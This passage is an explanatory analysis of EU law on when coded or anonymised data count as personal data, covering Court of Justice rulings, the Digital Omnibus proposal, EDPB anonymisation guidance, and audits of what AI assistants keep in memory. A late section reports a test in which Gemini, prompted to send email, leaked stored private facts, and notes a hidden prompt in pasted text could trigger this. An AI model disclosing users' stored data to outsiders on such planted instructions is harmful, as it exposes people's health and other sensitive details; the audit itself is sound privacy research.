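A truck's registration certificate lists its vehicle number alongside the name and address of the certificate holder. The Court held that the number is not personal data in itself but becomes personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person. A garage that sees its customers' certificates can do that. If a company owns the truck, the number might not lead to any individual. The Court left it to the German court to determine whether the dealers could identify owners, and added that if they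 could, the numbers would "indirectly" be personal data for Scania as well.

### Consent strings and a press release without a name

On 7 March 2024 the Court decided two more cases. One concerned IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, which had designed a system that records people's choices in cookie banners. The system turns each user's choices into a string of characters that websites and advertising companies share. The Belgian regulator fined the association, which argued that it could not itself connect the strings to anyone and had no direct access to its members' data.

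The Court held that a string is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address, because the combination can be used to profile and identify the user. IAB Europe's members had to give it the information needed to identify users if it asked, so it had reasonable means of identification even if it never did. A company therefore can't avoid the GDPR by leaving identifying data with its partners while keeping the right to demand it.

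The other case, OC v Commission, began with a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office about suspected misuse of a research grant in Greece. It omitted the scientist's name but gave her gender and nationality, the approximate size of the grant, the body that had awarded it, and the fact that her father worked at the university concerned. The General Court, which hears such cases first, had held that readers must be able to identify her from the press release itself.

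The Court of Justice disagreed. Readers could combine the details with other information, such as descriptions of funded projects on the internet, and people in her field who knew her career could recognise her. The Court ruled that the press release contained personal data and sent her claim for compensation back to the General Court. When a body publishes information about someone, the abilities of colleagues with special knowledge therefore count, not only those of an average reader.

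The Court also repeated the limit from Breyer that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk of identification is in reality insignificant, because the law prohibits identification or because it would take disproportionate time, money and work.

### Coded comments sent to a consultant

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of winding up the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later asked former shareholders and creditors for their views on whether they should receive compensation. They registered with proof of identity, then answered seven questions in an online form.

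Chiara (2025) reports in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* that 2,855 people sent 23,822 comments, and that 3,730 remained after the SRB removed duplicates and irrelevant material. The SRB sent 1,104 of these to Deloitte, the consulting firm that had prepared a valuation for it. Each comment had a random 33-character code that the SRB could use to trace the comment to a name on the register. Deloitte never had access to the register, and neither did the SRB staff who read the comments.

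Several participants complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, agreed, reasoning that the comments were still personal data because the SRB held the information needed to identify the authors. The General Court annulled that decision in 2023, saying the EDPS should have examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The EDPS appealed with the support of the EDPB, while the European Commission supported the SRB. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

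*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice's summary of its 4 September 2025 ruling, covers three questions that are easy to confuse.

One question was whether the comments related to a person. The General Court had held that the EDPS needed to analyse their content, purpose or effects before deciding this. The Court of Justice held that this analysis was unnecessary, because everyone agreed that the comments expressed personal opinions, and an opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it. An opinion is personal data only if someone can also identify its author.

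The Court then rejected the EDPS's claim that coded data are always personal for everyone. If they were, it reasoned, there would be no point in asking which means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use. Coding can prevent people other than the controller from identifying anyone, in which case the data may not be personal for them. *Between Nuance and Caution* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) derives two conditions for this from the judgment. The recipient must be unable to undo the protective measures, and those measures must actually prevent it from identifying people in other ways, such as by comparing the data with other sources. Keeping the key from the recipient meets only the first condition, because it doesn't prevent the recipient from matching the data with the electoral roll.

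The remaining question was whether the SRB should have told participants about Deloitte. The Court held that this depended only on whether the SRB could identify the participants when it collected their data. The SRB knew who they were, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments, whether or not the comments would be personal data for Deloitte. According to PPC Land, the Court explained that people need this information to decide whether to provide their data and to defend their rights against recipients later. By the same reasoning, the hospital has to tell Anna Berg about the consultant when it collects her data, even if the consultant can never find out who P-7731 is.

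The EDPS won the appeal but lost its main argument, which is why Chiara calls the result a "Pyrrhic victory". The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified anyone. It sent the case back to the General Court to examine the SRB's other complaint, about its right to good administration.

### Passing data to someone who can identify

Suppose the consultant sells the row "P-7731, 6.2" to an insurer that has an old hospital invoice showing both the code and Anna Berg's name. The row is personal data for the insurer, which can now connect her to her cholesterol reading. The sale also makes the row personal data for the consultant, who still doesn't know whom it concerns.

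Under the Court's rulings, the sale involves personal data. In the SRB case, the Court held that if a third party may have reasonable means of identifying someone, that person is identifiable "as regards both that transfer and any subsequent processing" by the third party. This builds on the Scania ruling, where the numbers could be personal data for the manufacturer because the dealers could use them to identify people. The consultant therefore needs a legal basis for sending the row to the insurer. The quoted words do not cover the months when the consultant only stored the row.

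Without this rule, a hospital and an insurer could put an intermediary between them and claim that the intermediary's sale fell outside the law. Chiara points out that the rule applies even if the sender doesn't know what the recipient has, so it can also cover a careless sender. A company whose data are not personal in its own hands therefore has reason to check who will receive them and impose conditions, even though the GDPR does not yet apply to it.

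### The proposal to change the definition

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to EU laws on data. It would have added three statements to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not necessarily be personal for everyone merely because someone could identify the person it relates to. It would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a "potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person. The proposal would also have let the Commission specify when coded data stop being personal for certain organisations.

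In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. They argued in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* that the definition went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also objected to letting the Commission decide which data is no longer personal, because that decision would determine where data-protection law applies.

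The Commission presented its text as a summary of the Court's rulings. That description is accurate for a consultant who only stores the row. The text differs from the rulings most clearly when the consultant passes the row on.

| Who has the row | Absolute view | Court's rulings | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with the key | Personal | Personal | Personal |
| Consultant who cannot identify anyone | Personal | Not personal | Not personal |
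| Consultant sending it to the insurer | Personal | Personal | Not personal |
| Insurer with the invoice | Personal | Personal | Personal |

The regulators were right on this point, because the explanatory text that accompanied the proposed definition contradicts the Court. That text, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), stated that passing the information on makes it personal "only for those third parties" who can identify the person. The definition could be defended on the ground that "potential" recipients are not actual ones, but the explanatory text also covers information that is actually passed on.

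The same Council document, dated 20 February 2026, removed the new definition. The Council represents the member states' governments, and France and Poland welcomed the removal in their written comments, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). By June, the Council's draft instead contained a separate article on pseudonymisation. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), this article would write the main elements of the SRB ruling into the GDPR, including that coded data might not identify anyone to people other than the controller. The EDPB would have six months to issue an opinion on how to apply it.

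Barczentewicz, who favours reform, complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council was giving more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The complaint has some basis. The EDPB's opinion would not directly bind companies or national regulators, but the Council acknowledges in its note that the opinion could lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

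The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it. The position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the definition is unchanged only on the surface, because the new rules on pseudonymisation are meant to make it easier to train AI systems on people's data.

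The European Parliament also has to agree. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting its position, said in July that the reform should not amend the definition of personal data, as Tar reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). But the campaign group noyb reviewed more than 1,000 amendments for its *Ranking* and found that members of the centre-right European People's Party had proposed limiting the scope of privacy protection. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. It cannot begin negotiating with the Council until it has done so, and the Court's rulings remain the law for now.

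### Arguments about the relative test

The consultant cannot send Anna Berg a copy of her data or warn her about a leak, because it doesn't know which row is hers. Chiara argues that applying all the GDPR's duties would burden someone in that position unnecessarily. This is a good argument against some duties, but Article 11 already deals with several of them. The absolute view would mainly require the consultant to have a legal basis, limit its use of the data and keep the data secure. Those duties could still help Anna Berg if someone stole the file.

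The relative test also gives the hospital a reason not to share the key, since a recipient without it may have no duties under the GDPR.

The EDPS (2025) argued before the Court that it was "wholly artificial" to consider the SRB and Deloitte separately, because they used the comments for the same purpose. This argument is most convincing for a *processor*, the GDPR's term for a contractor that works on the controller's instructions. Chiara warns that if coded data are not personal for a processor, it might reuse them for its own purposes, such as training algorithms. One answer is that a processor acts for the controller, so the controller's ability to identify people should count. The British regulator takes this approach in its guidance on anonymisation. The Court did not decide the point, because the EDPS had raised it too late.

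Stalla-Bourdillon criticises the Court for considering only the expected recipient. A recipient may need good security to keep data from someone who could identify people, but the GDPR does not require that security if the data are not personal for the recipient. The controller then has to impose it by contract. The Court also refers to legal prohibitions, but people who steal data are unlikely to obey a ban on re-identification.

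In the June note, the Council's presidency accepted that a relative definition could relieve companies of some duties. But it objected that the same data would be personal at one company and not at another, and that regulators would have to investigate what each company could do to identify people. Companies would also benefit from concluding that they could do little. Stalla-Bourdillon reads the SRB judgment as requiring whoever claims that data are anonymous to show why, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

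Whether data are personal for a recipient can also change while the data stay the same. Deloitte received people's opinions in 2019, when recognising an author from a short text would have taken a great deal of work. Language models can now do this for some people who have published a lot under their own names. A recipient that still had such comments would have to reconsider its original assessment.

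These arguments do not settle how the law should treat a code for which nobody has a key. In Breyer's case and the SRB's, someone else held the names, and the dispute was about whether the holder of the code could obtain them. Anna Berg's weather app recognises her phone without a list of names. Stalla-Bourdillon warns against a definition that plays down singling out when companies use it to profile people or act on them, and suggests relying on singling out alone where the potential harm is significant. The SRB case offers little guidance, because each comment had its own code and Deloitte could not tell whether two comments came from the same person. The consent strings are a closer comparison, but the Court relied on linking them to identifiers such as IP addresses. It has yet to rule on a company that can recognise someone for a year but has no way to learn their name.

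## How regulators apply the test to codes and datasets

The Court of Justice has ruled on whose ability to identify someone counts, but a hospital still has to work out how to check a particular table. The EDPB proposed a procedure for doing this in its draft guidelines of 7 July 2026. It took comments until 30 October, and the draft may still change.

The draft updates a 2014 opinion. According to Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom*, regulators at the time expected anonymisation to remove every means by which the controller or anyone else could identify a person, which included destroying the original identifiers. The draft instead follows the SRB ruling, so a hospital can keep its key and still give a consultant data that are anonymous to the consultant.

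The EDPB asks whether data relate to a person and whether anyone could distinguish that person from others and so treat that person differently.

### Deciding who might identify someone

Under the EDPB's *contextual approach*, a company lists everyone who might obtain the data and considers what each knows and could do. Under the *simplified approach*, it ignores these differences and asks whether identification is possible at all. The hospital would therefore treat the consultant's row, "P-7731, 6.2", as personal under the simplified approach, because the hospital's key makes identification possible. The same row could count as anonymous for the consultant under the contextual approach.

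A company that uses the contextual approach may overlook something a recipient knows and wrongly call its data anonymous. The simplified approach can be stricter than the law and treat anonymous data as personal, so someone who complains about a company can't use it to prove that the company's data are personal.

Depending on the circumstances, the people to consider may include dishonest employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. The EDPB advises against leaving people out just because they seem to have no motive, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. It generally assumes that people obey the law, unless there is evidence that they have broken a similar ban before or that nobody enforces it.

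In one of its examples, a media company gives altered data to a public authority and keeps the information needed to reverse the changes on its own servers. The company can expect the authority not to break into those servers. But criminals abroad have already broken into similar systems and could steal both the altered data and the information needed to reverse the changes. The data are therefore anonymous for the authority but personal for the criminals, and the company decides to improve its security. This partly answers the objection that thieves ignore bans on re-identification.

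The EDPB also explains how the test applies to contractors, which the Court did not do in the SRB case. In its view, an agency that analyses customer records on a retailer's instructions must treat them as personal if the retailer can identify the customers. A research institute that receives patient data from a hospital and decides for itself how to use them can judge whether they are personal based on its own ability to identify the patients.

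### One table and three criteria

The EDPB considers data anonymous if they meet three criteria. Suppose a sports centre runs a class for people with back pain and wants to publish this table about its five members.

| Row | Sex | Age | Visits in March | Takes painkillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | 30–49 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | F | 30–49 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | M | 30–49 | 2 | no |
| 4 | M | 30–49 | 2 | yes |
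| 5 | M | 50–69 | 9 | yes |

*No record isolation* requires every combination of values in the data to belong to at least two people. Rows 1 and 2 are identical, but each of the other rows is unique, so the table fails.

*No linkage* requires that nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to one about the same person in another dataset. A board at the sports centre's entrance names every class member who came more than five times in March, including Tomas Lind, with nine visits. Row 5 must be his, so the table fails again and reveals that he takes painkillers. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example of a board game shop that removes customers' names from its purchase records. Someone might still match the records to a public website where customers list the games they own.

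*No inference* requires that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it depends on the data rather than general knowledge and could affect that person's rights and interests. The two women in the class are Carla Moss and Ines Holt. Anyone who knows that Carla Moss attends can conclude from rows 1 and 2 that she takes painkillers, without knowing which row is hers.

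A guess about Ruth Keller, who has back pain but is not in the class, would not count, because it would be based on a general pattern. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that learns from old loans which kinds of customer tend not to repay, then applies that pattern to a new applicant. PPC Land suggests that a dataset can also fail because of a conclusion about someone who was never in it, but the loan example suggests that it cannot.

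The EDPB suggests testing whether a conclusion depends on a person's data by removing that person's record and producing the published data again. Without Carla Moss's row, the table would show one woman who takes painkillers. A reader would have reason to guess that Carla Moss does too, but couldn't be sure. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, but sets a numerical limit on how much the result may change.

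### What a failure means

When data fail a criterion, the company has to check whether the failure lets anyone identify a person. Rows 3 and 4, which belong to Peter Vance and Samir Aziz, are unique but harmless. A colleague who knows that Aziz came twice in March finds both rows and can't tell which is his. Only someone who already knows whether he takes painkillers could choose between them, and that person would learn nothing new.

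PPC Land reports a similar example from the draft, a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing connects the answers to a person, so the survey can still be anonymous. That conclusion may already be out of date for respondents whom a language model could identify from their writing.

The failures that affect Tomas Lind and Carla Moss reveal something about an identifiable person. The EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for everyone in a dataset, so the sports centre would have to treat the whole table as personal data unless it separated the risky rows from the others.

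If the centre instead gave the table to a researcher abroad who has never seen the board and does not know who attends the class, the table might be anonymous for the researcher. The EDPB reasons this way about the research institute's table of patients. It accepts that the table could leak, but considers it extremely unlikely that the patients' friends and family would receive it. This reasoning is convincing if a thief sells the table to a few buyers, but much less so if the thief posts it on a public website.

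Publishing only totals is usually safer. "Four of the five members take painkillers" does not reveal who the fifth is. If all five did, the total would reveal that each of them takes painkillers. Combining totals can also reveal information about one person. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company's six engineers together earn 550,000 euros, and an internal report shows that five of them together earn 480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns 70,000.

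An attack also has to be reliable enough for somebody to act on. For example, the EDPB does not count it as a failure of anonymisation when a method correctly infers one employee's salary but the attacker can't tell which employee that is. By the same reasoning, Cohen and Nissim's attack on k-anonymous tables might not count by itself, because the attacker can't tell which descriptions have worked.

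### An advertising firm that has only codes

A company doesn't need to apply the three criteria if it is clearly using data to treat particular people in particular ways. The EDPB gives the example of an advertising firm that knows website visitors only by pseudonyms computed from their device fingerprints. Several websites send the firm a record of the pages each visitor has opened, but no names, email addresses or IP addresses. The firm combines the visits into profiles and uses them to choose adverts.

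The EDPB's conclusion that these visitors are identified or identifiable can be reconciled with the SRB ruling. Deloitte and the advertising firm both had codes without names, but Deloitte could not use its codes to recognise an author again. The advertising firm can recognise returning browsers and show each one something different, without a key or anyone's help. Its data are therefore personal even on the relative view, provided that "identify" means what the EDPB takes it to mean.

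The Court has not confirmed that meaning for a company that has no way to learn a person's name. In the EDPB's example, the websites also withhold IP addresses, which mattered in the Court's ruling on consent strings. An article in the National Law Review argues that any new definition should deal explicitly with persistent identifiers. The EDPB's interpretation already does this, and it fits the purpose of the law better than one that would let the advertising firm profile people indefinitely.

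The EDPB's definition, however, is very wide and sets no minimum time. Even a code that lasts for a single page view distinguishes a visitor for long enough to choose an advert. Treating that code like one that lasts a year would do little to protect the visitor, since nobody could use it to build a history.

Suppose the consultant marks P-7731 as "high risk" and returns the list to the hospital, which then calls Anna Berg in for tests. The consultant still doesn't know her name, but its judgement has affected her care. Because the hospital can identify her, returning the list would probably make the row personal data for the consultant too, as selling it to the insurer would.

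Fingerprinting sometimes mistakes one browser for another, as the test of Fingerprint Pro showed. Such errors would not take the advertising firm outside the GDPR, because the EDPB does not require perfect accuracy and treats a technique as successful even if it works against only one person in a dataset.

### When identification gets cheaper

The EDPB observes that most known techniques for identifying people now run on ordinary computers within a reasonable time, so their cost rarely rules them out as means reasonably likely to be used. Finding the extra information needed to identify someone can still be expensive if it is spread over many places. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the cost of both running the techniques and finding the information.

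The experiments with language models support this. At the $1 to $4 per search that Lermen and colleagues paid, an attacker could run a search on each of Anthropic's 1,250 published interviews for at most $5,000. One person working by hand, at three hours per interview, would need about two working years.

Data that were once anonymous can therefore become personal even if nobody changes them. From then on, the controller is accountable for what it does with them. The EDPB recommends that companies leave a safety margin and repeat their assessments periodically, but it does not expect those that tested their data under the 2014 opinion to start again. PPC Land points out that the consequences are worse for a company whose data were never anonymous, because it has been processing personal data without a legal basis all along.

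Repeating an assessment protects only the data that an organization still controls. A hospital can't recall copies of a table it has published, so before publishing it has to allow for re-identification tools that may appear years later.

### Deleted names and patient codes

In 2018 the Danish taxi company Taxa 4x35 told inspectors that it anonymised its booking data after two years, but it deleted only the customer's name. It kept the phone number and the addresses of each trip for another three years. The phone number was the key to its database, and the company said it needed the number to develop its business. Inspectors found records of 8,873,333 trips more than two years old. In *The Danish Data Protection Agency proposes a DKK 1,2 million fine* (2019), the regulator rejected the excuse that the company's system made deletion difficult.

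In January 2023 a district court found the company guilty but set the fine at 100,000 kroner. It saw no proof that the company had gained financially, and it reduced the amount by two thirds because the case had taken so long. Neither reason concerned whether a phone number identifies a customer. Prosecutors appealed for a larger fine.

A phone number is an easy case because it is a direct identifier. But even if Taxa had replaced each number with a random code and destroyed the list connecting the two, the code would still have linked all of a customer's trips, and someone picked up forty times from the same detached house would have been easy to name. To make the data anonymous, the company would have had to break the link between trips and probably make the addresses less precise.

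The French regulator dealt with a code of this kind in the case of Cegedim Santé, which sells software that doctors use to manage appointments, patient files and prescriptions. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the company invited some doctors who used the software to join an "observatory" and extracted data from their patient files for studies. The data contained no names, but each patient had a code that linked successive visits to the same doctor. The regulator therefore treated the data as pseudonymised and fined the company 800,000 euros in its *Délibération SAN-2024-013 du 5 septembre 2024*.

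The company had also collected some of the information unlawfully. According to the summary *Commercial prospecting* on the EDPB's website, when a doctor in the observatory looked up a patient's insurance reimbursements for the past twelve months, the software automatically copied them into the patient's file, where the company could collect them. This was unlawful whether or not the data were anonymous, but a year of reimbursements would also make a patient's record easier to recognise.

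In 2026 Italy's regulator fined another health-data company, IQVIA.

### Hashes in America and intruders in Britain

The American FTC has reached a similar view of codes. In 2024 its staff told companies not to treat hashed personal information as anonymous. The FTC had already dealt with hashed codes in its 2015 case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers through the hardware addresses their phones broadcast. Nomi hashed the addresses but could still recognise a returning shopper.

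The FTC charged that Nomi had promised shoppers a way to opt out in stores and had not provided one. The FTC has no general privacy law to enforce, so it often relies on its power to act against misleading claims. It can therefore act more easily against a company that hashes phone numbers and falsely calls them anonymous than against one that makes no promises. Under the GDPR, whether data is personal does not depend on what the company has told its customers.

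Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends checking whether a reasonably competent, determined person with no prior knowledge could identify someone in the data. This is called the *motivated intruder test*. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records and can question people who may know more, but is assumed not to have specialist hacking skills or commit burglary.

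Such an intruder could name Tomas Lind by reading the board at the sports centre. To learn about Carla Moss, the intruder would first have to find out that she attends the class, perhaps by talking to other members. The test does not cover every attacker on the EDPB's list, and the intruder starts with less knowledge than a relative would have. But the test avoids arguments about motive, and a company can hire someone to carry it out.

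A failed attempt at re-identification is only limited evidence that people can't be identified. If a tester looks for 20 randomly chosen people and finds none, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The result also goes out of date, because an ordinary person with internet access can now use a language model.

### Google's search data

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give competing search engines, on fair terms, data about what people search for, see and click on. Google must anonymise any personal data first. The European Commission has drafted measures specifying how Google's parent company, Alphabet, should do this, and the EDPB's page *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* lists the board's comments on them.

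Search data are difficult to anonymise without making them less useful. Google's competitors have more to gain from rare searches than from common ones like "weather", where they can already learn what people want. But rare searches are also the most likely to identify someone, as the AOL logs showed.

The Commission therefore relies on contracts with the recipients to deal with the risk that remains after the data are altered. In its draft, the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore a contract. It accepts contracts only as a supplement to technical measures, and wants them to be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. The Commission's plan can meet that standard if altering the data removes most of the risk and someone inspects the recipients. Search engines are easier to inspect than the unknown readers of a public file.

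But a contract does not bind someone who steals the data, and each recipient is another place from which it could leak. In an invented example, if 20 companies held the data and each had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. The remaining risk of re-identification therefore matters even if every recipient keeps its promises.

### Criticism of the draft

The EDPB held an event to consult companies, campaign groups, lawyers and academics before it wrote the draft (EDPB, 2026). PPC Land puts the number of participants at 115.

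*Anonymisation After SRB*, by a commentator who favours reform, welcomes the contextual approach but finds the procedure too burdensome to simplify anything. The criticism is fair for the sports centre, which would have to consider a list of possible attackers, check three criteria and record its reasoning for a table of only five rows. It would do better to publish a total or nothing. The criticism is weaker for a company that sells access to the millions of patient records it holds.

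Privacy campaigners have the opposite concern. The group noyb objected to the Commission's proposed definition of personal data because companies that work with random identifiers, such as data brokers and advertising firms, could escape the GDPR by saying they can't identify anyone. The same commentator replies in *Context Is Not a Loophole* that much of the campaigners' response was poor legal analysis. The commentator argues that if contextual anonymisation becomes too unattractive, companies will keep processing personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements.

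The reply is persuasive for a hospital that would otherwise send researchers identifiable records, but less so for companies whose business depends on recognising people. The EDPB's advertising example answers the campaigners better because it keeps those companies subject to the law. Under either answer, a company still assesses its own data, and a regulator may not check that assessment until years later, as happened when Danish inspectors examined data that Taxa 4x35 called anonymous.

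## What AI assistants are found to store

Suppose Anna Berg asks an AI assistant to draft an email to her employer about time off to attend a diabetes clinic. She mentions her job, her town and the dates because the email needs them. The company that runs the assistant may keep this information in several places, and deleting it from one may not remove it from the others.

| Where it can remain | What it could contain | What she can do about it |
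|---|---|---|
| Memory entries | "User has diabetes" | Read and delete them, if the assistant lists them |
| Past conversations | The whole exchange, which some assistants can search later | Delete the conversation |
| Internal memory | Facts that the assistant can use but does not list | Nothing directly |
| Safety and security logs | Messages kept to investigate misuse or attacks | Usually nothing directly |
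| A model company's records of requests from other apps | Her messages, under a code from the app's developer | Ask the developer |

*Assistant memory* is information about a person that an assistant keeps after a conversation and can use in later ones. It includes memory entries, searchable conversations and internal memory. It can save an attacker work because one account already holds many of the facts that the attack on Hacker News users had to extract from their posts.

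The codes in the last row exist because many apps answer questions with another company's model. A recipe app, for example, might forward its users' questions to such a company with a code for each user, so that the company can recognise someone who repeatedly misuses the model without learning their name. The code has to stay the same for this to work, so it is a stable indirect identifier that links all of one person's questions. If it is a plain hash of an email address, the company could also match it with its own customers.

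Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) found in *FORGETMENOT* that most of the popular assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, have memory switched on by default. Mistral's assistant is an exception. They also found that several providers do not make clear in their policies how long they keep memories, or whether deleting a memory from the user's account also deletes it from the provider's systems.

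### Memories donated by ChatGPT users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the memory entries of real ChatGPT users. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who got copies of their data through the GDPR's right of access and donated them. The files record each time ChatGPT saved something to memory, along with the message that prompted it. They contain 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 users.

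84 entries (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked, which OpenAI's documentation says it may do with details that could be useful later.

The researchers found the requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they would have missed requests worded differently. The words they list are English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed three out of four requests, ChatGPT would have started 84% of the entries.

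GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data and 7% as containing *special-category data*, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Of the participants, 91% had at least one entry with personal data, and 54% had at least one with special-category data. Health was the most common special category, with 35% of participants having health data in their memories. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks.

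The shares of people are much higher than the shares of entries because each person had about 32 entries on average. If special-category entries had been spread at random, about 90% of people with 32 entries would have had at least one. The actual share was 54%, which suggests that these entries are concentrated in some people's accounts.

These percentages are rough. On a test set of 100 entries, two human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time, but GPT-4o agreed with them only 74% of the time. The 28% also depends on reading each entry by itself, so it is better understood as the share of entries with obviously personal details. In an account with a name or email address, nearly everything the assistant remembers about the user is information about an identifiable person, including an entry like "User likes Nirvana".

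Some entries went beyond what the user had said, such as the one about Nirvana, which came from a request for similar bands. GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words and another 14% as following logically from them. It classified the remaining 9% as having little or no support, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that it had no access to.

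Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewords questions before the user sends them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test with 36 questions, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the new versions to be less personal. Rewording may prevent a memory entry, but the question still comes from the same account. Someone who asks every week how to quit cannabis reveals much the same thing as someone who says they want to quit.

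### Facts that the memory list does not show

Donated data contain only what a company chooses to export. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou instead tested what assistants could reveal. They invented two people, each with 83 attributes, from blood type to immigration status, and chose unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they entered this information into free accounts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and the companion chatbot Replika.

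In one version of the test, the facts came up in ordinary conversation, without any request to remember them. The researchers then deleted the conversations but kept the memories. They read the list of memories, asked the assistant in general terms what it remembered, and asked about each attribute separately.

| Assistant | Attributes in the visible list | Revealed when asked about each one | Found by any of these methods |
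|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 34% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 31% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 59% |

Jarin and colleagues report that visible memory reveals about 20% less than the assistants store, by which they mean percentage points of the 83 attributes. On average, the lists showed 21% of the attributes and separate questions recovered 42%, so the lists omitted about half of what the questions recovered. These averages combine very different results. Claude's list was as complete as its answers to the separate questions, while Gemini and Copilot listed nothing.

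The missing facts are good evidence that users can't rely on the list, but they don't prove that each company keeps a hidden profile. An assistant might have drawn on the conversations the researchers had just deleted, if the company had not yet removed them from its systems.

In the other version of the test, the researchers pasted in a text, such as a personal email, that contained the facts along with words like "remember", and then asked for help with it. Copilot stored 65% of the attributes, compared with 40% after ordinary conversation, and Claude stored 47%, compared with 31%. Claude also stored half of the direct identifiers, such as phone numbers, after storing none from ordinary conversation. Someone who only wants a summary of an old email can therefore add to the assistant's memory by accident.

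### After deletion

The researchers then deleted the conversations and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table gives the share of answers to direct questions that revealed the right fact. The percentages are lower than in the previous table because they are shares of individual answers, whereas in the previous table a fact counted as stored if it appeared even once.

| Assistant | Ordinary conversation: memories kept | All deleted | Pasted text: memories kept | All deleted |
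|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

All five assistants still revealed some facts. Those from ChatGPT included a bowel disease and drug use, and Replika revealed suicidal thoughts. Gemini answered no direct question correctly after ordinary conversation, but it revealed some facts when asked indirectly, such as through a task that required the information.

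Complete deletion substantially reduced the leakage from Claude and Gemini. Jarin and colleagues conclude this about deletion in general, but after ordinary conversation ChatGPT still gave about three quarters as many right answers as before, and deletion made almost no difference to Copilot. Copilot's result after the pasted texts was completely different, which suggests that deletion went wrong in particular accounts. The audit used only two invented people, so it can't show how often that happens.

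The 48-hour wait is another limit, because a company that takes weeks to clear its systems would fail even if it eventually deleted everything. Testing the same accounts again later would show whether the facts disappear. Some of the lowest rates could also include lucky guesses, even though the values were unusual. The grading is a smaller concern. GPT-4.1's judgments of whether each answer revealed a fact matched those of human graders on 99% of 500 sample answers, a much better result than GPT-4o's in the study of donated memories.

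### Memory in outgoing email

An assistant that can send email can also leak what it has stored. The researchers tested this only with Gemini, because it was the only one of the five assistants that sent emails by itself during the audit. They prompted it to write to an outside address and counted a leak when the email contained a fact that was not in the current conversation. Leaks occurred in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once. The leaked attributes included a home address, a student visa status and treatment after a miscarriage.

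The researchers designed the prompts to draw out such facts, so 31.9% is not how often Gemini's ordinary emails reveal something private. An outsider would have to get a similar prompt into the user's conversation, for example by hiding it in text the user pastes. The test still shows that information can reach someone without access to the account. The test used one assistant and the same two invented people, with all memory switched on.

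### ChatGPT conversations as evidence in court

A court can require a company to keep conversations for longer than its own settings provide. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of its articles. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs. Willison explains in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order included temporary chats and the answers OpenAI supplied to developers, which previously had a 30-day retention policy. OpenAI said the order affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. While the order was in force, conversations that users deleted disappeared from their view but remained in OpenAI's storage.

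OpenAI later said it had restored users' control over their chats. But the content covered by the order was still in separate storage in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). Only a small legal and security team could use it, to meet legal obligations.

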